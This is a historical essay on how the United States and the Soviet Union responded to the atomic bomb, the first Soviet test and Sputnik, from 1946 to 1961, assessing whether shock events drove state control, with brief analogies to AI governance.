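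Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made the government the owner of fissionable material and, with minor exceptions, of the plants that produced it. It also created a category of secret information called "restricted data", which covered the design of atomic weapons and the production of fissionable material and its use for power. This information was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private scientist with no government contract, until the Commission released it. The Act also excluded Britain, the main foreign partner in the wartime project.

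Hiroshima does not explain all of this. The bombing made a public law unavoidable and gave Congress a reason to take atomic secrets seriously, but the strictness of the secrecy clauses owed much to the Gouzenko case, which involved no demonstration of technology. That case would still have meant far less to senators if they had never heard of an atomic bomb.

### The bomb as a danger to everyone

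Other people concluded from the bombing that no nation could safely keep the bomb to itself. Like state control, this idea was older than Hiroshima. Niels Bohr warned Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August that governments would face an arms race unless they agreed on international control. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. They proposed sharing the basic science and setting up international inspections.

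After August 1945 the idea spread far beyond a few advisers. By the end of the year scientists had formed groups to campaign for it, and the State Department had a plan. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to fear of the bomb, campaigning by scientists with new prestige, a feeling after the war that ordinary politics had failed, and the founding of the United Nations and other international bodies. A similar explosion in a calmer decade might have produced fewer plans for world control.

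Some of the support was tactical. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, had hoped to use the American monopoly to pressure the Soviets. He took up Bush's plan for gradual control after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. In December 1945 he went to Moscow, where Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Holloway finds it striking that this was the only exchange between the two governments on the subject before June 1946, and that it dealt only with arranging talks.

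The most detailed scheme was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer produced for the State Department. They thought inspection alone would fail because a government could convert its inspected plants to making bombs. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and carry out all the dangerous work itself. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no one state would have them all if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and facilities in stages once the Authority existed.

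Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Carnegie Endowment, *The Quick and the Dead*, 2005). This was a securitizing move on behalf of humanity. Few speakers have had better facilitating conditions, because Baruch was an American official offering, on certain terms, to give up the weapon that had destroyed two cities ten months earlier.

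The terms of the American plan were the problem. The Acheson–Lilienthal group had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*. Baruch insisted on punishment for violations and wanted to remove the great powers' Security Council veto in such cases. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets at the start, while the United States would have given up very little and could have withdrawn afterwards, losing little.

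Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counterproposal, which reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each country would punish offenders under its own law, and the veto would stay. The United States would have been the only country to disarm, since no other country had bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe think the quarrel over the veto probably didn't matter, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been war.

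In December 1946 the commission voted ten to none for a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the plan effectively ended there. Documents from Stalin's files show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, considered their position carefully. In November they added a call for permanent international inspection, after a Soviet scientific adviser complained that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* warns against inferring that they wanted an agreement. Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb was already more than a year old, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

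The United States also continued its atomic programme during the talks. In the summer of 1946 it exploded two atomic bombs among a fleet of target ships in the Pacific, and it invited each country in the negotiations to send two observers. The Soviet government sent a physicist and a geologist. The tests were a very deliberate demonstration, but there is no sign that they brought the two sides closer.

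### Why the national response won

Atomic energy between 1942 and 1946 is one of the three main cases in Nathan Sears's work on macrosecuritization. His dissertation abstract, in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, describes two competing accounts of danger, that the bomb threatens humanity and that a rival state threatens the nation. He expects the national account to prevail when the distribution of power is unstable, when its domestic supporters have more influence over the government, and when leaders fear the rival state more than they fear the technology.

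The record of 1946 fits all three conditions. One state had the bomb and another was racing to get it. The scientists who spoke for humanity had prestige but no control over the armed forces or the budget. Of the two leaders who mattered most, Truman was half persuaded of the case for international control and Stalin apparently never considered it. Because all three conditions were present, this case alone is not enough to determine which of them caused international control to fail. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that each of several causes would have been enough to produce it.

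Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham, who builds on Sears, puts more weight on disagreement about the threat itself. In *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, he argues that people at the time did not agree that the bomb endangered humanity's future or called for extraordinary measures. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their defences around the weapon and giving it up had become difficult. If he is right, even Hiroshima did not make the danger to humanity undeniable, though everyone accepted that the bomb could destroy a city.

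The bombing may have favoured the national reading. The world learned what an atomic bomb could do by watching one country use it against another. To see a common danger, Soviet leaders would have had to set aside that a rival had dropped the bomb and might threaten them with the next one. Bohr wanted Roosevelt to approach Stalin before any such demonstration. Holloway began his research sympathetic to this view but came to doubt that an early approach would have stopped Stalin, though he still thinks some frankness at Potsdam would have made relations less poisonous.

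### How much to credit to the bombing

Compared on the four marks of nuclear-style control, the two governments changed in different places.

| Mark | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Government ownership or monopoly | In place during the war; the 1946 Act made it peacetime law | In place already, as in all Soviet industry |
| Secrecy by statute | New in 1946 | Strict secrecy in place already; the decree tightened it |
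| Crash public funding | In place by the end of 1942 | New in August 1945 |
| Denial to others | In place, with a partial exception for Britain that the Act ended | In place already |

After Hiroshima, each state added what it had lacked. The Soviet change is the stronger evidence that a demonstration matters, because it came within two weeks, reversed settled disbelief and is hard to explain otherwise. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the bombing led Britain to restart its own project. All of these countries had government bomb projects during the war, so the bombing did not begin state control in any of them.

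The American law is weaker evidence that a demonstration was needed. If Japan had surrendered before August 1945, the government would still have owned the plants, the War Department would still have had its draft bill, and Congress would still have had to find out where the money had gone. Passing a law required disclosing the project, but the government could have done that with an announcement and no explosion. The law might then have been milder or slower to pass, since Congress would have had only officials' word that the bomb worked.

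## The first Soviet test and the American reply, 1949–1950

The American monopoly on the bomb ended after four years, when the Soviet Union exploded a plutonium bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Within eight months Truman had approved new plants for making bomb material and ordered work on a hydrogen bomb, and his advisers had written a plan for general rearmament. But the Soviet government had not announced the test, and much of the American response was already planned before it, so the sequence supports the missing-shock argument less well than it appears to.

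### Dust on a filter

Burr (2009) traces the detection of the first Soviet test back to an order of September 1947, in which the Army chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, told the Army Air Force to build a system for spotting foreign nuclear activity. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted such a system to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". The CIA's estimates of 1948 and 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as a possible one.

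On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters, and technicians found radioactive traces on them. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes such as earthquakes. This time the traces came from fission. Fission leaves radioactive elements that decay at different known rates, so their proportions in a sample show roughly when the explosion happened. A private contractor and the Los Alamos laboratory each analysed the debris. The Navy found more of it in rainwater, and British aircraft picked up traces near Scotland.

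Vannevar Bush chaired a panel that questioned the scientists on 19 September. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, reports that hundreds of samples from across the northern hemisphere agreed in composition and age. The panel concluded unanimously that the evidence fitted an atomic bomb exploded on 29 August. The next day, CIA analysts, who had little contact with the scientific side of intelligence, issued a paper repeating their estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb.

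### Truman decides to tell the public

Truman had doubts too. When David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, flew back from his holiday to urge a prompt announcement, Truman told him he was not certain that the Russians had the bomb. Truman also preferred to wait because Britain had just devalued the pound, American unions were threatening to strike, and the United Nations General Assembly was meeting in New York. The Commission feared a leak because about 300 people already knew. Oppenheimer thought Truman was trying to keep a secret that no longer existed.

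Truman changed his mind within days. On 23 September he announced that "an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R." (Truman Library, 1949). He gave no date and did not explain how the government knew. He also reminded Americans that other countries had always been likely to get the bomb. Hewlett and Duncan suggest that he avoided the word "weapon" because he still had reservations about the panel's report.

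The History News Network says the White House announced the Soviet test to pre-empt Soviet boasting. According to Burr, Soviet leaders had planned to keep the test secret so as not to give the United States a reason to speed up its own programme, and they did not know that the Americans could detect a test. Even after Truman's announcement they did not admit to a test, and tried to give the impression that they had had the bomb since 1947.

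The test therefore does not fit the definition of a demonstration event well. The public could not see it and had to take Truman's word that it had happened. It also displayed no new capability, since Hiroshima had already shown what an atomic bomb could do. The news was that a rival now had one. If Truman had waited for a quieter month to announce the test, it would not have affected public opinion until then unless someone leaked it. An AI company or intelligence agency that privately found an alarming capability would have a similar choice about whether to create a public event.

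Most newspapers reported the Soviet test without sensationalism. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was much more alarmed, and there was vague talk of military reprisals in its hearing room. When a clap of thunder startled the members, one exclaimed, "My God, that must be Number Two!" Pressure for a bigger response came mainly from this committee and a few scientists.

### Plans that were already waiting

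The first policy after the test was an expansion of bomb production that officials had already proposed. In July 1949, Truman wrote in *President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)* that the military would soon ask for a "sharp acceleration" of the programme. New plants would cost at least $300 million, and running costs would rise by about $60 million a year. He asked the secretaries of state and defense and Lilienthal to advise whether the country needed the expansion and whether cuts elsewhere in defence could pay for it.

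Their draft report reached the Commission on 14 September, after the first radioactive samples but before the panel had met. Only the Defense Department had made the case for more weapons, and the other two agencies had not seen its evidence. Hewlett and Duncan call the Soviet explosion "an impressive new argument" for the plan. Truman approved the expansion on 19 October. The plan included another extension of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, which Lilienthal had told Congress might cost $350 million, and $30 million of waterworks for a reactor at Hanford.

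Truman refused to ask Congress for extra money that autumn, partly because a last-minute request would make the government's reaction look stronger to the public than it was. Work had to start with $30 million from existing funds. The test probably made approval easier, and Truman's questions in July show that approval was not certain. But the main projects were already being planned before anyone knew of a Soviet bomb.

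### The argument over the hydrogen bomb

The test made more difference to the hydrogen bomb, which officials called the "Super". This weapon would use a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Adding deuterium would make the explosion bigger, with no obvious limit. Lilienthal (1949), in *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman*, reported the Commission's estimate that the weapon would be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

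Edward Teller, Oppenheimer and Hans Bethe had made the first calculations for a hydrogen bomb in 1942. In 1949 a small group at Los Alamos was still waiting for a computer that could carry the work further, and the Commission's programme was expected to produce such a weapon by about 1958. Truman seems not to have heard of the idea until October 1949, when an adviser raised it with him. Strauss had described it to the adviser over lunch.

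In a memorandum of 5 October, Strauss argued that the United States had enjoyed absolute superiority until 23 September but now had only a shrinking lead, which it could restore with a "quantum jump" in weapons. That same week Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, two Berkeley physicists, visited Teller at Los Alamos and then had lunch in Washington with Senator Brien McMahon, the Joint Committee's chairman. Oppenheimer wrote to James Conant that the committee had wanted "something tangible to chew on" since the announcement and had found it in the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. The test had created a demand for a response, and people who already wanted the hydrogen bomb could offer it as that response.

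The Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of senior scientists under Oppenheimer, for advice. At the end of October the eight members present unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Much of their case was technical. The theory was incomplete, and the bomb would probably need large amounts of tritium, a form of hydrogen, which would take up reactor capacity that could otherwise make plutonium. Still, they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years.

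They also objected to how the weapon would be used, because nobody could confine so large an explosion to military targets. In an annex to *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer (1949) and five colleagues called it a potential "weapon of genocide" whose dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". They thought existing atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with if the Soviet Union built a Super. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other nations to join it in a pledge not to develop one. The scientists still favored a military reply to the test, and recommended making more fissionable material and giving high priority to atomic weapons for battlefield use.

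Three of the five commissioners, Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, advised Truman on 9 November against developing the Super at that time. Lilienthal thought developing it would reinforce the illusion that atomic weapons were a cheap answer to the country's security problems. Smyth thought a refusal would be a gesture of good faith that could help reopen talks on international control. The other two, Strauss and Gordon Dean, preferred to approach Moscow secretly and, if that failed, to develop the weapon with the military's agreement.

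In *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, McMahon accused opponents of the Super of contradicting themselves by calling it uniquely terrible while also saying it would add little to American strength. By his figures, a Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles would equal about 143 fission bombs. He also asked why the Soviet test should make anyone abandon a weapon that the Commission had already planned to build. He saw the test as a reason to do in two years what the country had planned to do in eight.

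The contradiction is weaker than McMahon thought. A weapon can be uniquely destructive and still add little if few targets are big enough for it. McMahon reported that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles. The Commission also told Truman that a Super programme might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956. McMahon made a stronger point when he asked what would happen if the Soviet Union built the weapon first.

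The fear that only the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb decided the argument in favor of building one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote on 23 November that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one "would be intolerable", and that this decisively outweighed moral objections. Two days later, Strauss (1949) wrote in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that the Kremlin would not believe an American promise not to build the bomb. He also disputed the Commission's warning that perhaps ten such bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, citing newer studies that put the number at many hundreds.

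As in 1946, officials were choosing whether to treat a weapon as a danger to humanity or to the nation. The scientists described the hydrogen bomb itself as the threat, while McMahon, Strauss and the Joint Chiefs said the threat was a Soviet monopoly of it. The Soviet test supported the second view but not the first, because it showed that Moscow could build advanced weapons sooner than Americans expected.

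### The decision and the spy

On 31 January 1950 Truman directed the Commission to determine whether a hydrogen bomb was technically feasible. The order was more cautious than its reputation suggests. According to the catalogue entry for his letter, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), the Commission and the Defense Department would jointly decide the scale and pace of the work. His public announcement, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), made the order sound routine by describing it as an instruction to "continue" work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

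Nobody had exploded a hydrogen bomb, and nobody yet knew how to build one. Truman acted on an estimate that it would probably work and on fear that a rival would build one first, much as Roosevelt had in 1941. But Hiroshima had since made physicists' predictions about bombs much easier to believe.

Days later British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who had passed plutonium bomb designs to Moscow from Los Alamos. The arrest helped answer Senator Edwin Johnson, who had asked the CIA in October how the Soviets had found the best method so quickly without help. Time's *THE ATOM* adds that Fuchs had known of early American work on the Super while he was spying. The arrest came too late to have influenced Truman's decision, but anyone who wanted to reverse it now had to consider that Moscow might have had the American ideas for years.

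### A rearmament plan without money

In a second order on 31 January, Truman told the secretaries of state and defense to re-examine national strategy in view of the Soviet Union's probable atomic bombs and possible hydrogen bombs. The result was *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council report of April 1950 that called for a massive increase in military spending. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government into responding, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*.

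There were other reasons for this report besides the Soviet test. Mao Zedong's communists had taken control of China in the same months. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, the National Security Council had also ordered a general review of American commitments and military power on 5 January, almost four weeks before Truman's directive.

NSC-68 had little effect on spending in the spring of 1950. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* says the report at first seemed bound to be discarded. By the usual round figures, Truman held defence spending near $13 billion a year until North Korea invaded South Korea in June, after which it rose to more than three times that level. The planned bomb factories would cost a few hundred million dollars, and McMahon estimated that developing the hydrogen bomb would cost $200 million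 to $300 million, while the Korean War added more than $25 billion a year to defence spending.

The test may have helped cause the Korean War. Burr writes that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support the North Korean invasion. If so, the test also contributed to American rearmament in this way, and that effect did not depend on Americans knowing about the test.

### If the Soviet test had come later

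A stronger claim for the test is that without it neither the hydrogen bomb decision nor NSC-68 would have come when they did. This is very probably right about the hydrogen bomb. Strauss told Truman that the debate began with a memorandum Strauss wrote after the test was announced. He had an interest in saying so, but the Commission's memorandum of 9 November, which three of his opponents signed, also begins with the discovery of the Soviet explosion. A project with a target date of about 1958 became a presidential decision within nineteen weeks of the announcement, and its supporters cited the test as their reason for haste.

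The case is weaker for NSC-68. Its terms of reference include the Soviet bomb, but Mao's victory and the review already under way might have led to a similar report without it, perhaps in less alarmed language. NSC-68 is also weak evidence of what a shock can do, because it called for rearmament and did not get the money.

A later Soviet test would probably have set off the same argument at a later date. The episode therefore supports the claim that an event can speed up a government's response, but it cannot show that a government needs an event to begin. It also shows that such an event can leave the overall defence budget almost untouched. Because of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Truman did not have to take over an industry, get a secrecy law passed or create an agency to build the hydrogen bomb. Officials in 1949 were deciding how much more to do with powers they already held, whereas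 officials dealing with AI in 2026 would first have to acquire such powers from private firms. The four months between Truman's announcement and his decision are a poor guide to how long that would take.

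## Sputnik and the new agencies, 1957–1958

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a metal sphere 22 inches across that weighed about 184 pounds and sent out a steady radio beep. The public had learned of the Soviet atomic test of 1949 only from Truman's announcement, but radio stations across the United States could pick up Sputnik's signal directly. The new agencies and the education act followed within a year, though the American missile and satellite programmes had begun before Sputnik.

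### What Washington had already decided

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting* recounts that the United States began developing one, Atlas, in 1954 and added a second, Titan, early in 1955. A panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then asked the government to formally recognize the work as "a nationally supported effort of highest priority". Bowie (1955) passed this wording on to the State Department in *Memorandum From the Director of the Policy Planning Staff*.

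The minutes of the National Security Council (1955) for 8 September show that officials agreed a substantial Soviet lead in ICBMs would have "the gravest repercussions" for national security, and put the missile above all other programmes unless the president directed otherwise. They spent much of the meeting debating whether to pursue it with "all possible speed" or "all practicable speed". Herbert Hoover Jr., the acting secretary of state, wanted "possible" and compared the missile to the Manhattan Project, where the stakes had justified waste. George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, thought the choice was between a sensible approach and a crash approach. The council settled on "practicable". Eisenhower had already let the council know that he did not want a Manhattan-type crash programme, and he approved the decision on 13 September, according to the CIA's *Intercontinental Ballistic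 Missile (ICBM) and Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile (IRBM) Programs* (1960).

A small group of officials had therefore accepted the long-range missile as a security threat two years before Sputnik, without any demonstration. Donald Quarles, who spoke for the Air Force, described the missile effort as a multi-billion-dollar programme.

Officials at the same meeting also worried that the Soviets would be first to show the world an ICBM. Hoover said that nothing could damage American foreign relations more. Vice-President Nixon concluded that the allies had to believe the United States had the missile, so an early experimental one was worth having. The council asked the State Department to report by 1 December on how a Soviet demonstration would affect American foreign policy.

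The satellite was a separate and less urgent project. Scientists had called for satellites to be launched during the International Geophysical Year, a programme of joint research that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Eisenhower approved an American one in May 1955, and his press secretary announced it in July. NASA's *Announcement of first artificial satellite* lists as the government's unstated aims the prestige of being first and "freedom of space", the principle that a satellite may pass over any country. Eisenhower wanted to establish the principle before he sent up spy satellites. A Soviet academician replied within days that his country would launch a satellite too. Most Americans apparently forgot about the plan within weeks, according to NASA's *Vanguard*.

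Several advisers urged Eisenhower to launch a satellite quickly. Nelson Rockefeller, an assistant to the president, wrote in May 1955 of "a race that we cannot afford to lose". That autumn the administration nevertheless chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which had two stages still in development, over an Army proposal that used the existing Redstone missile and could have been ready a year earlier. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, explain that Eisenhower wanted the better scientific instruments and did not want the satellite to slow down the missiles or expose their technology. His advisers correctly predicted the propaganda blow, but their warnings did not change his priorities.

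American intelligence on Soviet rockets was patchy. *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020) uses declassified files to show that intercepted radio traffic revealed building work at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, from 1955. U-2 spy planes photographed the site at an angle on 5 August 1957 and took excellent photographs on 28 August. But the Americans could not detect launches from there. They learned of the first Soviet ICBM test, on 21 August, from a Soviet news agency five days later, and of Sputnik from the Soviet announcement.

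Officials knew that a Soviet satellite launch was coming, but not when. Ryan and Keeley, writing in the CIA's own journal, argue that officials were not surprised. The agency had estimated in March 1957 that the Soviets could orbit a satellite that year. In July, however, its analysts still thought the evidence too thin to say when a launch was probable, and a 1958 CIA review admitted that "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite". Ryan and Keeley also say that U-2 evidence of Tyuratam reached Eisenhower in May 1957. David is more likely to be right in dating the first photographs to August, because he lists the flights by number.

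### From the launch to Explorer

Eisenhower had a reason to be calm about Sputnik that he could not share. The satellite crossed many borders and no government protested. On 8 October he and Quarles agreed that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally" by establishing freedom of space, and Eisenhower asked about a reconnaissance satellite. According to NASA's history of its own origins, he told reporters the next day that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air". He did not mention the U-2 photographs, which had persuaded him that the Soviets were not far ahead in missiles. Robert Divine's *The Sputnik Challenge*, which Ryan and Keeley cite, records that the CIA's director advised him in November to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites. He refused, though the disclosure might have quietened his critics.

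Those critics were mostly Democrats. Senator Richard Russell said that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon", although by his own account the CIA had kept senior members of Congress informed about Soviet rockets. Senator Stuart Symington called for a special session of Congress and a missile "czar". Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, joked that the better American satellite might come with chrome trim and automatic windscreen wipers. Time's *The Race to Come* pointed out that the same Congress had cut about $2 billion from the defence budget despite Eisenhower's pleas.

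On 3 November the Soviets launched Sputnik 2, with a dog named Laika on board. Its payload weighed 1,118 pounds, and American analysts calculated that an ICBM with the same propulsion could carry a 2,000-pound warhead 5,500 nautical miles. They therefore learned more about Soviet missiles from the second satellite than from the first. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* credits the American press outcry over the first Sputnik with convincing the Soviets to go ahead with the second.

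Four days later a panel of outside experts gave the National Security Council the secret Gaither report. Eisenhower had commissioned it in the spring to look at civil defence, so this work too began before Sputnik. Paul Nitze, who had led the writing of NSC-68, drafted much of the report. The panel warned that Soviet missiles might threaten the American bomber force by 1959, and it proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of the plan, including the shelters. The report's alarming conclusions leaked to the newspapers in December.

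Johnson opened Senate hearings on American missiles and satellites on 25 November, with Edward Teller and Vannevar Bush among the first witnesses. On 6 December a Vanguard rocket rose a few feet and exploded. Eisenhower had asked for an Army rocket as a backup on 8 October, but the order did not reach the Army's rocket team until 8 November. The team launched Explorer 1, the first American satellite, on 31 January 1958. Johnson's subcommittee had published its recommendations the week before.

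### Who was alarmed

Polls from the first weeks after Sputnik's launch show a milder reaction among Americans than the panic that histories often describe. Many of these polls appear in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958), which records a talk the social psychologist Donald Michael gave a year after the launch. When the Opinion Research Corporation asked how the country stood against the Soviet Union, 13 per cent said it had fallen dangerously behind, 36 per cent said it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent thought it was at least level. In Minnesota, 65 per cent believed the United States could launch its own satellite within 30 days.

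People in Washington and Chicago were about evenly split when Gallup asked whether Sputnik was a blow to American prestige. Michael reported that 50 per cent said yes. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of space in American foreign policy, reports that 43 per cent thought it was a serious blow and 46 per cent did not.

In a Baltimore survey, about 60 per cent of people had heard of a satellite, but only about 17 per cent had a realistic notion of what one was, and weeks of newspaper diagrams barely changed these figures. The Globalist's *America and Sputnik* holds that Sputnik's effect depended on people being able to see and hear it. But by Michael's estimate, only 4 per cent of Americans had seen either Sputnik two months after the first launch, so nearly everyone knew of the sight only from reading about it.

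Many Americans did care about Sputnik. In Baltimore 59 per cent named the satellite as the most important event of the previous week. That is high for any single news story, and the competition included the World Series and the school integration crisis in Little Rock, Arkansas, although *The Province of All Mankind* treats the figure as low. Hundreds of people wrote to the White House to demand more spending or to scold the president, though people who write such letters are seldom typical. Others wrote that they hoped satellites would bring peace. *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears*, a study of newspapers and readers' letters, also finds no single story of crisis.

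Opinion shifted as the coverage went on. *Life* magazine published "The Case for Being Panicky", and Gallup soon found that half of Americans thought the Soviets led in long-range rockets, according to American Heritage. That belief was reasonable after two Soviet satellites and an American failure. But it came after politicians and the press had raised the alarm, so it cannot explain why they did.

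Michael thought that policy-makers in Washington and the "issue-makers" of the press both assumed the public was far more aroused than it was. If there was any trauma, it was in Washington. Many of the people sounding the alarm also had something to gain. Johnson's aide George Reedy told him in an October memorandum that the issue, properly handled, could unite the Democrats and make him president. The editor of *Aviation Week*, a trade magazine for the industry that would build the rockets, attacked Eisenhower in a series of editorials. Wernher von Braun, the Army's chief rocket engineer, was dining with the incoming defence secretary, Neil McElroy, when the news arrived, and at once pressed him for permission to launch a satellite.

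The alarm had a real basis, since the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM and American allies were worried. The United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) concluded within two weeks that American prestige had suffered a severe blow and that allied governments feared a shift in military power, much as Hoover had predicted. But new laws and budgets depended on Congress, and many of its members seem to have acted on a public panic that the early polls do not show.

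### ARPA, NASA and the education act

The Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) on 7 February 1958. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy gave it the military's space and missile-defence projects, partly to stop the Army, Navy and Air Force from running rival programmes. The usual figure for its first appropriation is $520 million. ARPA soon lost most of its space work to the services and to NASA, the new civilian agency, and turned to more general research.

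That civilian agency was not Eisenhower's first choice. Killian, by then his science adviser, told him in February of "great pressure in the Congress and elsewhere" to do some space work outside the Defense Department. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Eisenhower answered that defence aims in space came first because they affected the country's immediate safety. By April he had sent Congress a bill to create the agency. Its supporters wanted a contrast with Nikita Khrushchev's military boasting and, according to *The Province of All Mankind*, hoped to keep the armed services from spending the space budget on fanciful weapons.

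Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July 1958, and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened on 1 October. It absorbed the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, an aircraft research body founded in 1915 that had about 8,000 staff and a budget of about $100 million a year. The Act left weapons and military operations to the Defense Department. It required NASA to share information about its work as widely as was practicable and appropriate, and allowed it to cooperate with other countries. Unlike the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Space Act did not impose state ownership or automatic secrecy on its field. In 1962 the telephone company AT&T paid NASA to launch Telstar, a communications satellite that the company owned.

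The National Defense Education Act followed on 2 September 1958. It provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. In it, Congress declared that the nation's security required the fullest development of young people's skills, and spoke of a "present emergency". This is the language of a securitizing move, but the Act used it to justify loans and grants, which normal politics allows. Earlier bills for federal aid to schools had failed over segregation, church schools and fear of federal control, and the word "defense" helped this one overcome those objections.

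Funding for basic research also rose, from 0.12 per cent of gross national product in 1953 to 0.38 per cent in 1968, according to American Heritage. That period begins well before Sputnik and includes the whole build-up to the Moon landings, so the increase is weak evidence of the effect of one launch.

Sputnik also revived the idea of international control. Six days after the launch, Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, compared space with the atom and urged governments not to miss a second chance. Within about a year, American diplomats were backing a United Nations committee on the peaceful uses of outer space, which became the forum for negotiating the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The treaty succeeded where Baruch had failed partly because it required much less. Neither side had to give up its missiles or hand its launch sites to an international owner.

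### Space exploration on the four marks

The response looks different for civilian space exploration and for the military rockets and satellites beside it.

| Mark | Space exploration, 1958 | Missiles and spy satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Government ownership or monopoly | No legal monopoly, though the government was almost the only customer | The government owned the weapons and private firms built them, before and after Sputnik |
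| Secrecy by statute | No; the Space Act favoured publication, with exceptions for classified work | Strict secrecy under existing security law |
| Crash public funding | No; more money, but no order to reach a goal at any cost | Top priority from 1955; Eisenhower refused a crash programme |
| Denial to others | No; NASA could work with foreign scientists | Yes, with help for Britain as an exception |

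Space exploration met none of the four marks in 1958. Sputnik, the best-known technology shock of the Cold War, led to the creation of NASA, a civilian agency that published its results. Military space work came closer to nuclear-style control, but most of that control was in place before October 1957. The main addition was Corona, a secret spy satellite project run by the CIA and the Air Force, which Eisenhower approved in February 1958. The public did not learn its purpose for decades.

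The absence of a state takeover is weaker evidence than it looks, because in 1957 the armed services already paid for nearly every large American rocket and there was no private space industry to seize. Secrecy and denial are a better test, because Eisenhower and Congress could have chosen either. They chose openness because they expected it to win more foreign goodwill, and because the military programmes could stay hidden behind it.

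### Gagarin and Apollo

The decision to send Americans to the Moon, which people often trace to Sputnik, came more than three years after the satellite's launch. In his last months in office Eisenhower declined to fund a lunar landing, and in March 1961 John F. Kennedy put off NASA's request for money for the Apollo spacecraft. On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. On 20 April Kennedy asked Johnson, now vice-president, to find a space programme that the United States could win, and on 25 May he asked Congress to commit the country to a Moon landing before the end of the decade. He estimated the extra cost at $7 billion to $9 billion over the next five years.

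Apollo was a crash programme, so space exploration acquired one of the four marks in 1961. It remained civilian, and its launches were televised. Kennedy had put off funding the spacecraft only weeks before Gagarin's flight, so the timing is good evidence that the flight mattered. The Bay of Pigs gave him another reason to want a success, and the two events came too close together to separate their effects. Commentators who announce a "Sputnik moment" for AI usually have in mind a national effort on the scale of Apollo, which Sputnik alone did not cause.

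### Cause or opportunity

Sputnik may have caused the burst of activity in 1957 and 1958, or it may have given people who already had proposals the chance to pass them. Political scientists call such a chance a policy window.

Missiles fit the second reading best. Cutler (1958), in *Briefing Note for the 353d NSC Meeting by Cutler*, reminded the council in January that the ICBM had had highest priority since September 1955. Sputnik brought the defence programmes more money, including about $1.3 billion requested from Congress that month, but this expanded an existing policy. The administration had also turned down the Army's satellite proposal in 1955, then took it up within days of the launch. Supporters of federal scholarships in Congress and the administration had likewise been preparing education bills before October 1957. Sputnik may be why one of them passed, since similar bills had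 failed for years.

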